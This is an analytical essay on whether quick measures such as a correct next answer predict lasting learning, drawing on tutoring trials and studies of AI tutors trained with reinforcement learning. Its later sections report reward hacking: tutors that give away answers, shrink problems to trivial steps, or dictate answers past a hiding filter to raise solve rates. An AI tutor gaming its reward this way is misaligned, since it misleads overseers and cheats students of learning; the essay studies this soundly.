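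In one of the paper's real examples, a biology question about membrane proteins, 77% of second attempts were correct after a lesson paragraph and 69% after a hint that "mono-" means single. Average ability was higher after the hint (0.195 against 0.088), and the paper uses this to show that the best help for the current question may not be the best for the session. But the difference in ability may be noise, because each average has a margin of error of about 0.12. Welch's test on the combined reward gives t ≈ 0.55, so by the researchers' own rule the tutor should show the paragraph.

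### What students gained

The researchers first evaluated their policies on past data, training on 80% of the sessions and testing on the rest. The clearest differences appeared on 178 biology questions where analysis of variance had found significant differences in ability:

| Measure used to choose the help | Correct second attempts | Ability | Session success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50.1% | 0.146 | 80.6% |
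| Second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 | 81.6% |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 | 81.9% |
| Session success | 57.3% | 0.237 | 81.7% |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 | 82.0% |

On these questions, the proxy improved ability a little over half as much as direct training did. So there is a trade-off between the current question and later ones, which the single protein example could not establish. By contrast, choosing hints by session success gave practically the same success rate as choosing by second attempts, and worse results on everything else.

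The table somewhat overstates how well direct training on ability works. The researchers selected the 178 questions because ability differed in the full data, which included the sessions they later used for testing. About 67 of the 1,336 biology questions would qualify by chance alone. For those questions, part of the apparent benefit of choosing hints by ability comes from the winner's curse.

Across all 1,336 questions, the per-question test made little difference. Choosing hints by second-attempt correctness on every question raised that correctness from 55.1% to 66.6% and ability from 0.058 to 0.101. The policy that used the test and the combined reward reached 66.4% and 0.104. Almost all of the average benefit therefore came from the simple proxy, and the test mattered mainly on the minority of questions where the data could support a different choice.

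In spring and summer 2023, the researchers tried the policy with the test on live students. They randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions to the learned policy or to random help.

| Course | Correct second attempts, random → learned | Ability, random → learned | Session success, random → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.866 → 1.013 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.933 → 1.126 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
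| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.566 → 0.718 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.707 → 0.759 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.991 → 1.075 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.139 → 1.197 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Second attempts improved by 4 to 10 percentage points. Every other average rose too, but in physics, which had the fewest sessions and the fewest pieces of help per question, the gains in ability and session success were within the margin of error. Judging by the published margins, the gains in ability ranged from about 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations. These gains are small, but they took little extra work because the help already existed. Session success rose more than in the tests on past data, probably because those tests measured one piece of help at a time, while live students received well-chosen help throughout the session.

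This experiment is good evidence that the learned policy works better than choosing help at random. It cannot confirm that training on the proxy works better than training directly on ability, because no group of live students received a policy trained directly on ability.

### Too few students per hint

Even a quick outcome needs a lot of data. *Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning* (Prihar, Haim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. For two months from November 2021, when students asked for help with a problem, the platform chose which help to show either at random or by Thompson sampling. This method keeps a probability distribution over each piece of help's success rate, and the distribution narrows as results come in. At each request, it draws one random value from every distribution and shows the help with the highest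 draw. Promising help therefore appears more often, but help with few results is still shown sometimes.

Success meant the student got the next graded problem right on the first attempt. This happened 33.4% of the time with Thompson sampling and 33.1% with random choice. With about 41,000 scored requests for each method, that difference is only about one standard error.

Prihar and colleagues blame the lack of data. The requests covered 2,923 problems, and Thompson sampling had recommended each piece of help only 6.5 times on average. With that few trials, an observed success rate of about a third has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for second attempts in the CK-12 biology data. Only very large differences between pieces of help would be detectable on ASSISTments.

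The choice of outcome probably made matters worse. Students reach the next problem almost as quickly as they make a second attempt, but it is a different problem, so an explanation of the previous one may have little effect on how they do. This can make the measure noisy even though it is fast.

One way to deal with the shortage is to learn across questions instead of treating each hint separately. Prihar and colleagues proposed a decision tree that uses features of the students, problems and help. In a simulation on past data, it raised the success rate from 33.8% to 39.0%. But when each simulated day brought new students or new problems, it reached only about 35.7%, about the same as Thompson sampling. In *Learning to Compare Hints*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the better of two hints from the text of the question, the answer and the hints. It was most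 accurate on pairs where the choice mattered most, and designers can use it on new hints before any student has seen them.

### Right answers without learning

Removing a wrong option, the earlier example of causal Goodhart, can substantially raise the success rate on second attempts. A student who gets a four-option question wrong and then guesses among the remaining options has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the tutor removes another wrong option, the chance rises to one in two. The student gains 17 percentage points while learning only that one answer is wrong, whereas the average piece of help in biology raised second-attempt success by only 6.1 points.

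A first letter can work the same way. *How to activate students’ natural desire to test themselves* reports an experiment in which people practised word pairs with none, two, four or all six letters of the answer visible. The number of letters had a very large effect on accuracy during practice, but someone who sees all six only has to copy them.

In biology, the learned CK-12 policy removed an option on 27% of multiple-choice questions and showed the first letter on about a third of fill-in-the-blank and short-answer questions. Some of these choices may be good teaching, since a small hint can help a student remember a half-forgotten word. The paper reports how often the policy chose each type of help, but not how students' ability changed afterwards, so it is hard to tell which choices were good teaching.

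*AdaTutor* (2026) tested different kinds of feedback on simulated students with assigned gaps in their knowledge. Revealing the answer raised immediate accuracy to 82.5% but changed none of their recorded knowledge. That result is easy to obtain in software built to represent knowledge separately from answers, so it is more an illustration than evidence about children. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) found that plain, direct feedback led to the best immediate revisions, ahead of versions with additional information. It cautions that the feedback that best helps students correct an error now may not best help them remember the material later.

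The live results are somewhat reassuring. The ability measure depends on students' first answers, so it should not have risen if the CK-12 policy had merely given answers away. Session success is weaker evidence, because its definition does not require the ten correct answers to be first attempts. Optimisation pressure was also low, because the policy typically chose among three to six expert-written pieces of help.

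But ability is itself a proxy, because it describes performance within one practice session, on questions about one topic that mostly test recall. When a piece of help affected students' ability scores differently, the most common reason was the question's position in the session, probably because help near the end can influence fewer later answers. A hint that students remember for a year could score no better than one they forget by the next morning.

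## Does a correct next answer predict lasting ability?

The CK-12 policy raised students' estimated ability within a practice session, but the benefits of tutoring are meant to last long after the session ends. Researchers have compared quick measures with a test at the end of the assignment, an exam without help, and grades in later courses. The quick measures correlate well with the end-of-assignment test but not with later grades. The passage of time is only part of the reason, because with some kinds of help the correlation breaks down within minutes.

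### A test at the end of the assignment

Earlier experiments on ASSISTments judged each piece of help by whether the student answered the next problem correctly, which seemed sensible in theory, but nobody had checked this measure. Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures*, checked it using 31 randomised experiments from the platform. In each experiment, each student received one version of a teaching feature several times during an assignment, then took a post-test. One experiment on the platform, for example, compared multiple-choice problems with open-response ones. Some experiments tested more than two versions, so there were 51 comparisons, with records from 26,060 students.

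For each of the 51 comparisons, the researchers estimated the effect on post-test scores and on several measures of what students did on the problem right after they first encountered the feature. They then correlated the two sets of effects across the comparisons.

| Measure on the next problem | Correlation with effect on post-test |
|---|---|
| Correct on the first try, without help | 0.62 |
| Student asked for help | −0.59 |
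| Number of attempts | −0.16 |
| Time to first response | 0.04 |
| Student made no attempt | −0.01 |
| Neural network trained to predict students' post-test scores | 0.60 |
| Neural network trained to predict effects on post-test scores | 0.49 |

Among the simple measures, only correctness and requests for help had significant correlations. The neural networks used every click and pause on the problem but did no better than a record of whether the student answered correctly. The second network had only 51 effects to learn from. Prihar and colleagues also suspect that the networks learned patterns specific to one topic. For instance, students may take longer on geometry than on algebra, regardless of what they have learned.

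The researchers took three criteria for a good surrogate from the statistics of medical trials:

1. As the effect on the proxy increases, the effect on the target moves consistently in one direction.
2. When the effect on the proxy is zero, the effect on the target is also zero.
3. The effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target.

They treated a high correlation as evidence for the first and third. For the second, they fitted a straight line through the 51 points and tested whether its intercept differed significantly from zero. It did not for any measure, but with only 51 noisy points, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. By these criteria, next-problem correctness was the best proxy.

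### Why 0.62 is not the effect correlation

The correlation of 0.62 is between estimated effects, and both estimates contain sampling noise. The average experiment had about 840 students. With two groups of 420, the noise in the effect on next-problem correctness has a standard deviation of up to 3.5 percentage points, which may well be as large as the true effects. The two estimates also share noise because they come from the same students.

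The formula for the raw correlation shows how this affects the result. If both estimates have the same reliability r, it becomes

raw correlation = rρ + (1 − r)c,

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two estimates. Here c is roughly the person-level correlation between getting the next problem right and scoring well on the post-test, among students who saw the same version. The raw correlation is therefore a weighted average of ρ and c. If c is below 0.62, ρ must be above it, and if c is above 0.62, ρ must be below it.

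A single right or wrong answer usually predicts a test score only moderately well. If c is 0.4 and noise makes up half the variance of each estimate, ρ is 0.84. For ρ to be as low as 0.3, c would have to be about 0.7 and noise about 80% of the variance. The first case seems more likely, so next-problem correctness is probably a better proxy for this post-test than 0.62 suggests. But with 51 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the raw correlation would run from about 0.42 to 0.77 even if the comparisons were all independent, and many of them share a control group. Splitting the students in each experiment at random, as described earlier for online experiments, would remove the shared noise.

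### What the post-test leaves out

A high ρ for this target would not show that a correct answer predicts lasting ability. Prihar and colleagues point out that the two measures are nearly the same, since the post-test only checks whether students can solve similar problems a little later. They suspect that it measures performance rather than learning, which requires students to remember the material and apply it elsewhere. Some assignments also required three correct answers in a row before the post-test, so students who had received worse help could catch up by practising longer. This probably removed much of the difference between versions.

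The assignments also suited the proxy because each one drilled a single skill, so the next problem tested what the help had just explained. But in CK-12's biology sessions, where the questions cover many separate facts, getting a question right on the second attempt was almost unrelated to getting the next one right.

Prihar and colleagues left out students who did not finish the post-test, and used only experiments in which completion rates did not differ significantly. That made the comparison cleaner, but a feature can improve the next answer and also make students more likely to quit. *When the Finish Line Moves* (Lim, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied an ASSISTments feature that inserts a similar problem after a mistake. Students who saw the extra problem scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the next one, even when a skipped problem counted as zero. Their odds of finishing the assignment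 were 18% lower, which for a typical student means the probability of finishing fell from about 87% to 85%.

The extra length did not fully explain the drop, and Lim and colleagues suggest that students give up when the end of an assignment seems to get further away. Teachers chose whether to turn the feature on, so other differences between classes could partly explain both results.

### An exam without the tutor

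On ASSISTments, an answer to the next problem counted as correct only if the student had not asked for help. The result can be very different when students still have help available for the answers used as the proxy.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The school had already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions during practice:

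- The control group used only course books and notes.
- The GPT Base group could also chat with GPT-4, which had instructions to help with the problem.
- The GPT Tutor group used the same chat program, but its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told GPT-4 to give hints without revealing the full answer.

The scores below combine the control group's averages with the estimated effects in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

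| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. A school that used practice scores to choose among GPT Base, GPT Tutor and books would pick GPT Tutor. If it had only GPT Base and books to choose from, it would pick GPT Base, even though students did worse on the exam with it.

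Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because students took the exam in the same session as the practice. More likely, they copied answers. The researchers gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, students who used it got lower practice scores, but their scores on the matching exam problems were not detectably lower. If they had learned a faulty method, they should have repeated it on the exam. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

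The chat records support this account. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over time they more often asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt.

Asking students would not have revealed the problem. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. So GPT Tutor would also have scored higher than books on a satisfaction survey, another quick proxy.

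### Grades in the next course

The US Air Force Academy offers a rare chance to follow the effects of teaching for longer. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to professors at random, and every student in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams. The professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient marker cannot favour their own class. Students must then take courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they did badly in the introductory course.

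Carrell and West estimated two effects for each calculus professor, one on grades in calculus and the other on grades in later courses. Measured in standard deviations of student grades, the effects had standard deviations across professors of 0.052 and 0.050. If professors who raised calculus grades more also tended to raise later grades more, the covariance between the two effects would be positive. The estimated covariance was −0.0004 and not statistically significant. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about −0.15 between the effects.

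With a true correlation of −0.15, a dean who judged professors by calculus grades would do slightly worse than chance. Under the normal model, even with unlimited data on calculus grades, the dean would get the sign of a professor's effect on later grades right only 45% of the time.

Carrell and West draw the stronger conclusion that professors who excel at raising current grades harm later grades on average, and they report a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings of professors. But those rankings use shrunken estimates, and shrinkage can make the correlation look more negative than it is. When a professor's students do well in both courses, a model that allows for shared noise attributes much of that success to an able group of students. It gives more weight to differences between the two results, which pushes the two estimates for each professor apart. In a rough calculation with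 140 students per professor and a noise correlation of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.15 becomes about −0.5 between the shrunken estimates. The data are therefore good evidence against a strong positive link but only weakly support a strong negative one.

Carrell and West also compared professors by rank and experience. Students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, but better in later courses. Both gaps were about 0.7 standard deviations of the professor effects, though these figures also come from shrunken estimates. One possible reason is that all the professors see the exam in advance. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced professors stick to the tested material while more experienced ones teach more broadly. Students' ratings of professors correlated positively with success in the current course and negatively with success in later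 ones. The professor who ranked last for students' later grades ranked seventh for their calculus grades and sixth for ratings.

Fading alone would weaken the proxy much less. Carrell and West cite two estimates of how much of a schoolteacher's effect on test scores remains a year later, 20% and roughly 50%. If every teacher's effect shrank to a fifth of its original size, the teachers would keep the same order and ρ would still be 1. Fading would even strengthen the case for judging by current scores, because smaller effects on the target are harder to detect. At the academy, by contrast, most professors who did well on one measure did not do well on the other.

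### Why easier practice can teach less

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what people can do during practice or immediately afterwards, and learning as the relatively permanent change that lets them remember something later and use it in new situations. A tutor can directly observe only performance, but students can perform better without learning anything that lasts, and can learn even when their performance doesn't improve.

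People and animals can learn a lot without any visible improvement. In Tolman and Honzik's 1930 maze experiment, rats that received no food at the end kept making many errors for ten days. When food appeared on day 11, their error rate quickly fell to that of rats that had received food all along, so they must have learned the layout earlier. In Krueger's 1929 experiment, two groups studied word lists until they could recall every word. One group then stopped, while the other doubled its number of trials. The second group remembered more when tested up to 28 days later. Next-answer correctness would not have shown this benefit, since both groups had already reached a perfect score.

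Performance can also improve at the expense of learning. People who practise the same thing in one block usually improve faster at first, but they remember less later than people who spread out their practice. Baddeley and Longman found in 1978, for example, that British postal workers learned a new way of typing postcodes more effectively when they spread their practice over more days. A tutor that arranged problems to maximise the chance of a correct next answer would tend to group similar problems together, and students would tend to remember less of the material later.

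Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain these results with two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it is established. In their theory, recalling something adds more storage strength when retrieval strength is low, so that recall takes some effort. A hint that shows the first letter briefly raises retrieval strength, so the student is more likely to answer correctly but may gain less storage strength. Harder practice is not always better, though, because a student who cannot recall the answer at all gets none of this benefit.

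Soderstrom and Bjork add that people often mistake smooth practice for lasting learning, so they may prefer worse ways of studying. The overconfident students in the GPT Tutor group fit this pattern.

### When the proxy improves and the target gets worse

In the extreme case, a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy goes with a better target, yet the treatment makes the target worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) call this a surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and show that it can happen even with proxies that satisfy several formal statistical criteria.

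The standard example comes from heart medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that abnormal heart rhythms were associated with deaths from heart disease, so a drug that reduced these rhythms won approval. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested such drugs in patients who had survived a heart attack. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) who received flecainide or encainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) who received a placebo.

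A simple equation shows how this can happen:

effect on target = b × effect on proxy + direct effect.

Here b is how much the target improves for each unit of improvement in the proxy, and the direct effect covers every other way the treatment changes the target. In CAST, the direct effect was harmful enough to outweigh any benefit from steadier heart rhythms.

Buyse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of direct harm. If the harm is unrelated to the proxy, we can still expect a treatment that improves the proxy more to do more for the target. If the harm grows in proportion to the improvement in the proxy, that advantage can disappear. If each unit of improvement in the proxy brings the target benefit b and direct harm d, the total effect on the target is (b − d) × effect on proxy. When d exceeds b, the treatments that improve the proxy most harm the target most.

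Help that does part of a student's work is likely to cause harm of this second kind. The more of the solution a hint reveals, the more likely the student is to answer correctly and the less the student has to work out. GPT Base also fits the definition of the surrogate paradox. Students with better grades from the previous year did better in both practice and the exam, but GPT Base raised practice scores and lowered exam scores.

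### Trials in which near and later measures agree

Help can also improve both kinds of measure. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions on the website of Eedi, an education company. If they got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a prewritten hint about their mistake, and the others chatted with a tutor. The website chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or approved or edited drafts by LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching.

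| Help after a mistake | Same question, second attempt | Any later answer correct in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The three kinds of help rank in the same order on every measure, so choosing the one with the best results on second attempts would also have led to the best result on the next topic. But with only three options, two unrelated measures would agree on the full order by chance one time in six.

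The sizes of the effects agree less well. Human tutors beat hints by 26 percentage points on second attempts, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. LearnLM beat human tutors by less than 2 points on second attempts and by 5.5 points on the next topic. The 95% credible interval for that last figure runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the difference may be partly or wholly luck, although the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Second attempts could not have shown much difference between the two kinds of tutoring, since more than nine in ten were correct.

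LearnLM was instructed to guide pupils towards finding their own mistakes without revealing the answer, which probably helped to keep the measures in agreement. The human tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with at most a tiny change. GPT Tutor had similar instructions but did not improve exam scores, so withholding the answer may prevent harm without guaranteeing a benefit.

The next unit came soon after the help, and the trial did not measure long-term learning. Doing so would have been difficult because each pupil in the tutoring group switched between human tutors and LearnLM from session to session. The LearnLM Team recommends giving each student one kind of support for several months and then using an outside test.

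The *Research Spotlight* of the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, describes a trial reported in 2026 that followed students through a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The students had an AI tutor, and researchers randomly gave them either a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard or a personal sequence, in which an algorithm adjusted the difficulty according to each student's results and conversations with the tutor. Students with personal sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam.

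This is encouraging evidence that software can use what happens during practice to improve a later result. The algorithm also used the conversations, so the result does not directly test correctness as a proxy. The share of correct answers is a poor goal when a program controls difficulty, because the program can raise it by choosing easier problems.

### Which kinds of help break the link

A correct next answer seems to predict later ability most reliably when the options are different explanations of the same skill and students must then answer a new problem unaided. The ASSISTments experiments come closest to this, but students were tested only immediately afterwards.

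Help that supplies part of the answer is the clearest reason a correct next answer may not predict lasting ability. The GPT-4 experiment found harm within a single session, and the same reasoning applies to removing a wrong option or showing the first letter. Strong evidence also shows that easier or more concentrated practice can improve performance while weakening memory, but much of it comes from experiments on word lists and physical skills rather than school subjects. Teaching closely to a known exam is a plausible third cause, though it is only a guess at why the two sets of grades diverged at the Air Force Academy.

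The link depends on the kind of help, so designers cannot safely assume that a correlation found in one set of options holds in another. Suppose nine hints, each explaining a step differently, raise second-attempt success by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 percentage points, and raise later exam scores in exact proportion. The correlation between the two effects is then 1. If a tenth hint shows the answer, raising second-attempt success by 40 points without changing exam scores, the correlation across all ten hints falls to −0.23.

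If there were ten times as many explanations and still only one hint that prints the answer, the correlation would look respectable, at about 0.4, but that hint would still have the best second attempts.

They could catch this hint by judging help by whether students can solve a new problem that tests the same skill, with the hint no longer on the screen. That measure is almost as quick to collect as the result of a second attempt, though noisier. It would not show whether students still remember the method a month later or can use it in an engineering course.

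## AI tutors trained to produce correct answers

The CK-12 tutor could only choose among a few pieces of help that experts had written. A language model writes its own help, so training one to produce correct answers means searching a far larger set of options, including stating the answer. Several research groups have trained tutors this way since 2025. Training needs far more conversations than a school could supply, so the groups used language models as the students too.

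The groups used two training methods. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The updated model produces new outputs for further training, so its behaviour can change a lot from where it started. In preference optimisation, researchers collect pairs of outputs and mark the better one in each, and training raises its probability relative to the other. The common version, direct preference optimisation, usually uses a fixed set of pairs.

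### Rewarding a correct next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded something very close to the next answer. They used MathDial, a collection of conversations about school mathematics in which crowd workers play the tutor and GPT-3.5 plays a student who has made a mistake. For each tutor turn, they gathered candidate messages from the crowd worker, GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and scored each one:

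score = w × predicted chance of a correct reply + (1 − w) × teaching quality.

The predicted chance came from a student model, a language model trained to predict from the conversation so far whether the student's next reply will be correct. GPT-4o graded teaching quality with a rubric that covers accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and whether the message withholds the final answer. The researchers set w to 0.5 and paired up candidates whose scores differed clearly. After training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's messages, they tuned it on 9,662 pairs.

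On new conversations, the student model predicted a correct reply 65% of the time after the tuned tutor's messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the crowd workers. The tuned tutor scored almost the same as GPT-4o for teaching quality (9.37 against 9.40 out of 10).

The tuned tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation, a trader buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, which gave a predicted chance of 59%. The tuned tutor asked "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which gave 84%. Scarlatos and colleagues regard such concrete, manageable questions as good tutoring, and GPT-4o's message did give away more of the solution. But asking easier questions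 is also the simplest way to raise a success rate, and here the tuned tutor had already decided what the student should calculate.

No real student used the tutor, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their work. They also evaluated it with the same student model that scored its training data, so the 65% shows only that training raised the proxy. The student model predicts fairly well on MathDial. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, it assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. As with the headlines and clicks, this does not show that it can tell which of four messages would help the same student most, because it could score this well by recognising easy questions and able students.

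As a small check, two university students ranked messages in 50 situations by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The tuned tutor had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the crowd workers and 2.13 for GPT-4o. However, the two students' rankings barely agreed with each other (rank correlation of 0.06) or with the student model's (0.08).

### Rewarding success after the conversation

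Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded the result of a whole conversation instead of the next reply. At ETH Zurich, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as the tutor. Llama-3.1-8B played the student. After discussing a difficult mathematics problem for up to 16 turns, the student attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate. Other language models judged whether the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful in some other way, and the reward was

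reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0).

The penalty λ is the amount of reward the tutor loses when the judges notice it stating the answer. Suppose careful questioning leads to a solve rate of 60% and stating the answer leads to 100%. With no penalty, stating the answer earns 1.0 and questioning earns 0.6. If λ is 0.5 and the judges always notice, stating the answer earns only 0.5, so questioning is better. If they notice only half the time, stating the answer earns 0.75 on average and is again the better strategy.

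The researchers trained versions with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. The last column shows a separate teaching-quality score that was not used in the reward.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
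| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Without a penalty, training more than tripled the rise in solve rate but produced a tutor that gave away the answer in nine conversations out of ten. This tutor ranked best on the proxy but worst on the separate score. Even a moderate penalty prevented most of these giveaways while keeping most of the improvement. But the results do not change steadily with λ, so designers would have to find a good value by trial and error. Tutors trained with low penalties also used shortcuts, such as reducing the remaining work to "2+3=?".

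The same thing happened outside mathematics. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes an AI tutor that guides groups of students towards a medical diagnosis. An early version of its reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon.

### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trace the problem to the way the earlier ETH study tested the student. If the student retakes the same problem with the conversation in view, it can just copy an answer that the tutor has stated. Telling is then the easiest way to raise the solve rate, and the penalty has to pull in the opposite direction. They changed the test so that telling would no longer have this advantage:

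1. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites each practice problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. The researchers keep a variant only if Gemini can solve it afresh and it is about as hard as the original.
2. Before any tutoring, the simulated student attempts the variant 16 times.
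3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor never sees the variant.
4. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", leaving only what the student wrote.
5. With those notes in view, the student attempts the variant another 16 times. The learning gain is the improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 25% to 40% counts as 0.15/0.75 = 0.2.
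6. A judge applies two pass-or-fail gates: everything the tutor stated must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. If the conversation fails either gate, its reward is −0.2 whatever the student learned.

A tutor fails the second gate if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" Positive gains also shrink if the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are too long.

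Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small tutor, each with one part removed, to find out which parts mattered. For the last two columns, a separate scoring model compared the tutor's message with the one a human teacher wrote at the same point, in MathDial and in real conversations from Eedi.

| Training | Learning gain on variant | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher, MathDial | Preferred to human teacher, Eedi |
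|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

The learning gains are practically the same, given a margin of error of about 0.04 on each, but without the gates the tutor gave away the solution twice as often. The learning gain alone therefore could not separate teaching from telling, even when it was measured on an unseen problem with the tutor's words hidden. Macina and colleagues explain that telling no longer increased the reward but did not reduce it either, so training did not remove it. The gates penalise telling. They do not have to be balanced against the learning gain, because telling no longer raises it, and the same settings worked for tutors of four sizes.

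The 13% in the third row is misleading. That tutor often used up its word limit on hidden reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message cannot reveal a solution. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The similar gains may reflect a weakness of the simulated student rather than of the test. The student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. A child might well learn less by copying, and then the same test would distinguish better between the tutors. Much of the gain also came from the student's own attempts. Two models that gave the student the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

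One of those two was the team's 2025 tutor, and the other was the model it started from. On the practised problem, students gained 0.22 with the trained tutor and 0.18 with the starting model. On the variant, they gained 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. These differences are within the margins of error, and there is no sign that the earlier training helped students with even a closely related problem.

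The new method did better, raising the gain on variants from 0.22 to 0.29 for the largest tutor (27 billion parameters), although the share of solutions handed over stayed at 9%. The researchers also tested this tutor on TutorMoments, a benchmark with a different simulated student and a different judge. Its score for giving suitable support rose from 0.60 to 0.96, and its score for avoiding too much help from 0.52 to 0.76. On the Eedi conversations, however, the scoring model rated it above the human teacher slightly less often than before training (82% against 84%).

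Training also changed behaviour that was not explicitly part of the reward. The largest tutor asked the student to justify something in 22% of its moves, up from 9%. This makes sense because an explanation in the student's own words stays visible during the test. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Good teachers gradually withdraw support, but the benefit comes over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

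The program hides the tutor's words, but during development some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in a message that the program would not hide. The correctness gate therefore also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

### The simulated student is a proxy too

These experiments use success a few minutes later as a proxy for lasting ability, and a simulated student in place of a real one. Simulating the student removes a lot of noise. In a typical run, Macina and colleagues simulate 256 conversations at each of 100 training steps and test the student 16 times after each conversation, which gives about 410,000 scored attempts in roughly half a day. They can also put the same student through 16 different conversations about the same problem, each time with no memory of the others, whereas a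 real student would remember what they had already learned.

By running more simulations, designers can bring the proxy's reliability as close to 1 as their computing budget allows, but the proxy's quality cannot exceed ρ, the correlation between a tutoring strategy's effects on simulated students and its effects on real ones. More simulation does not raise ρ, and neither ETH study estimated it.

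Evidence from real conversations suggests that simulated students can imitate real ones poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi. They gave language models the start of a chat and asked for the student's next message. GPT-4.1, given a prompt adapted from the 2025 ETH study, reproduced only 2% of the real students' mistakes and generally answered correctly too often. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same chat, it reproduced only 19%.

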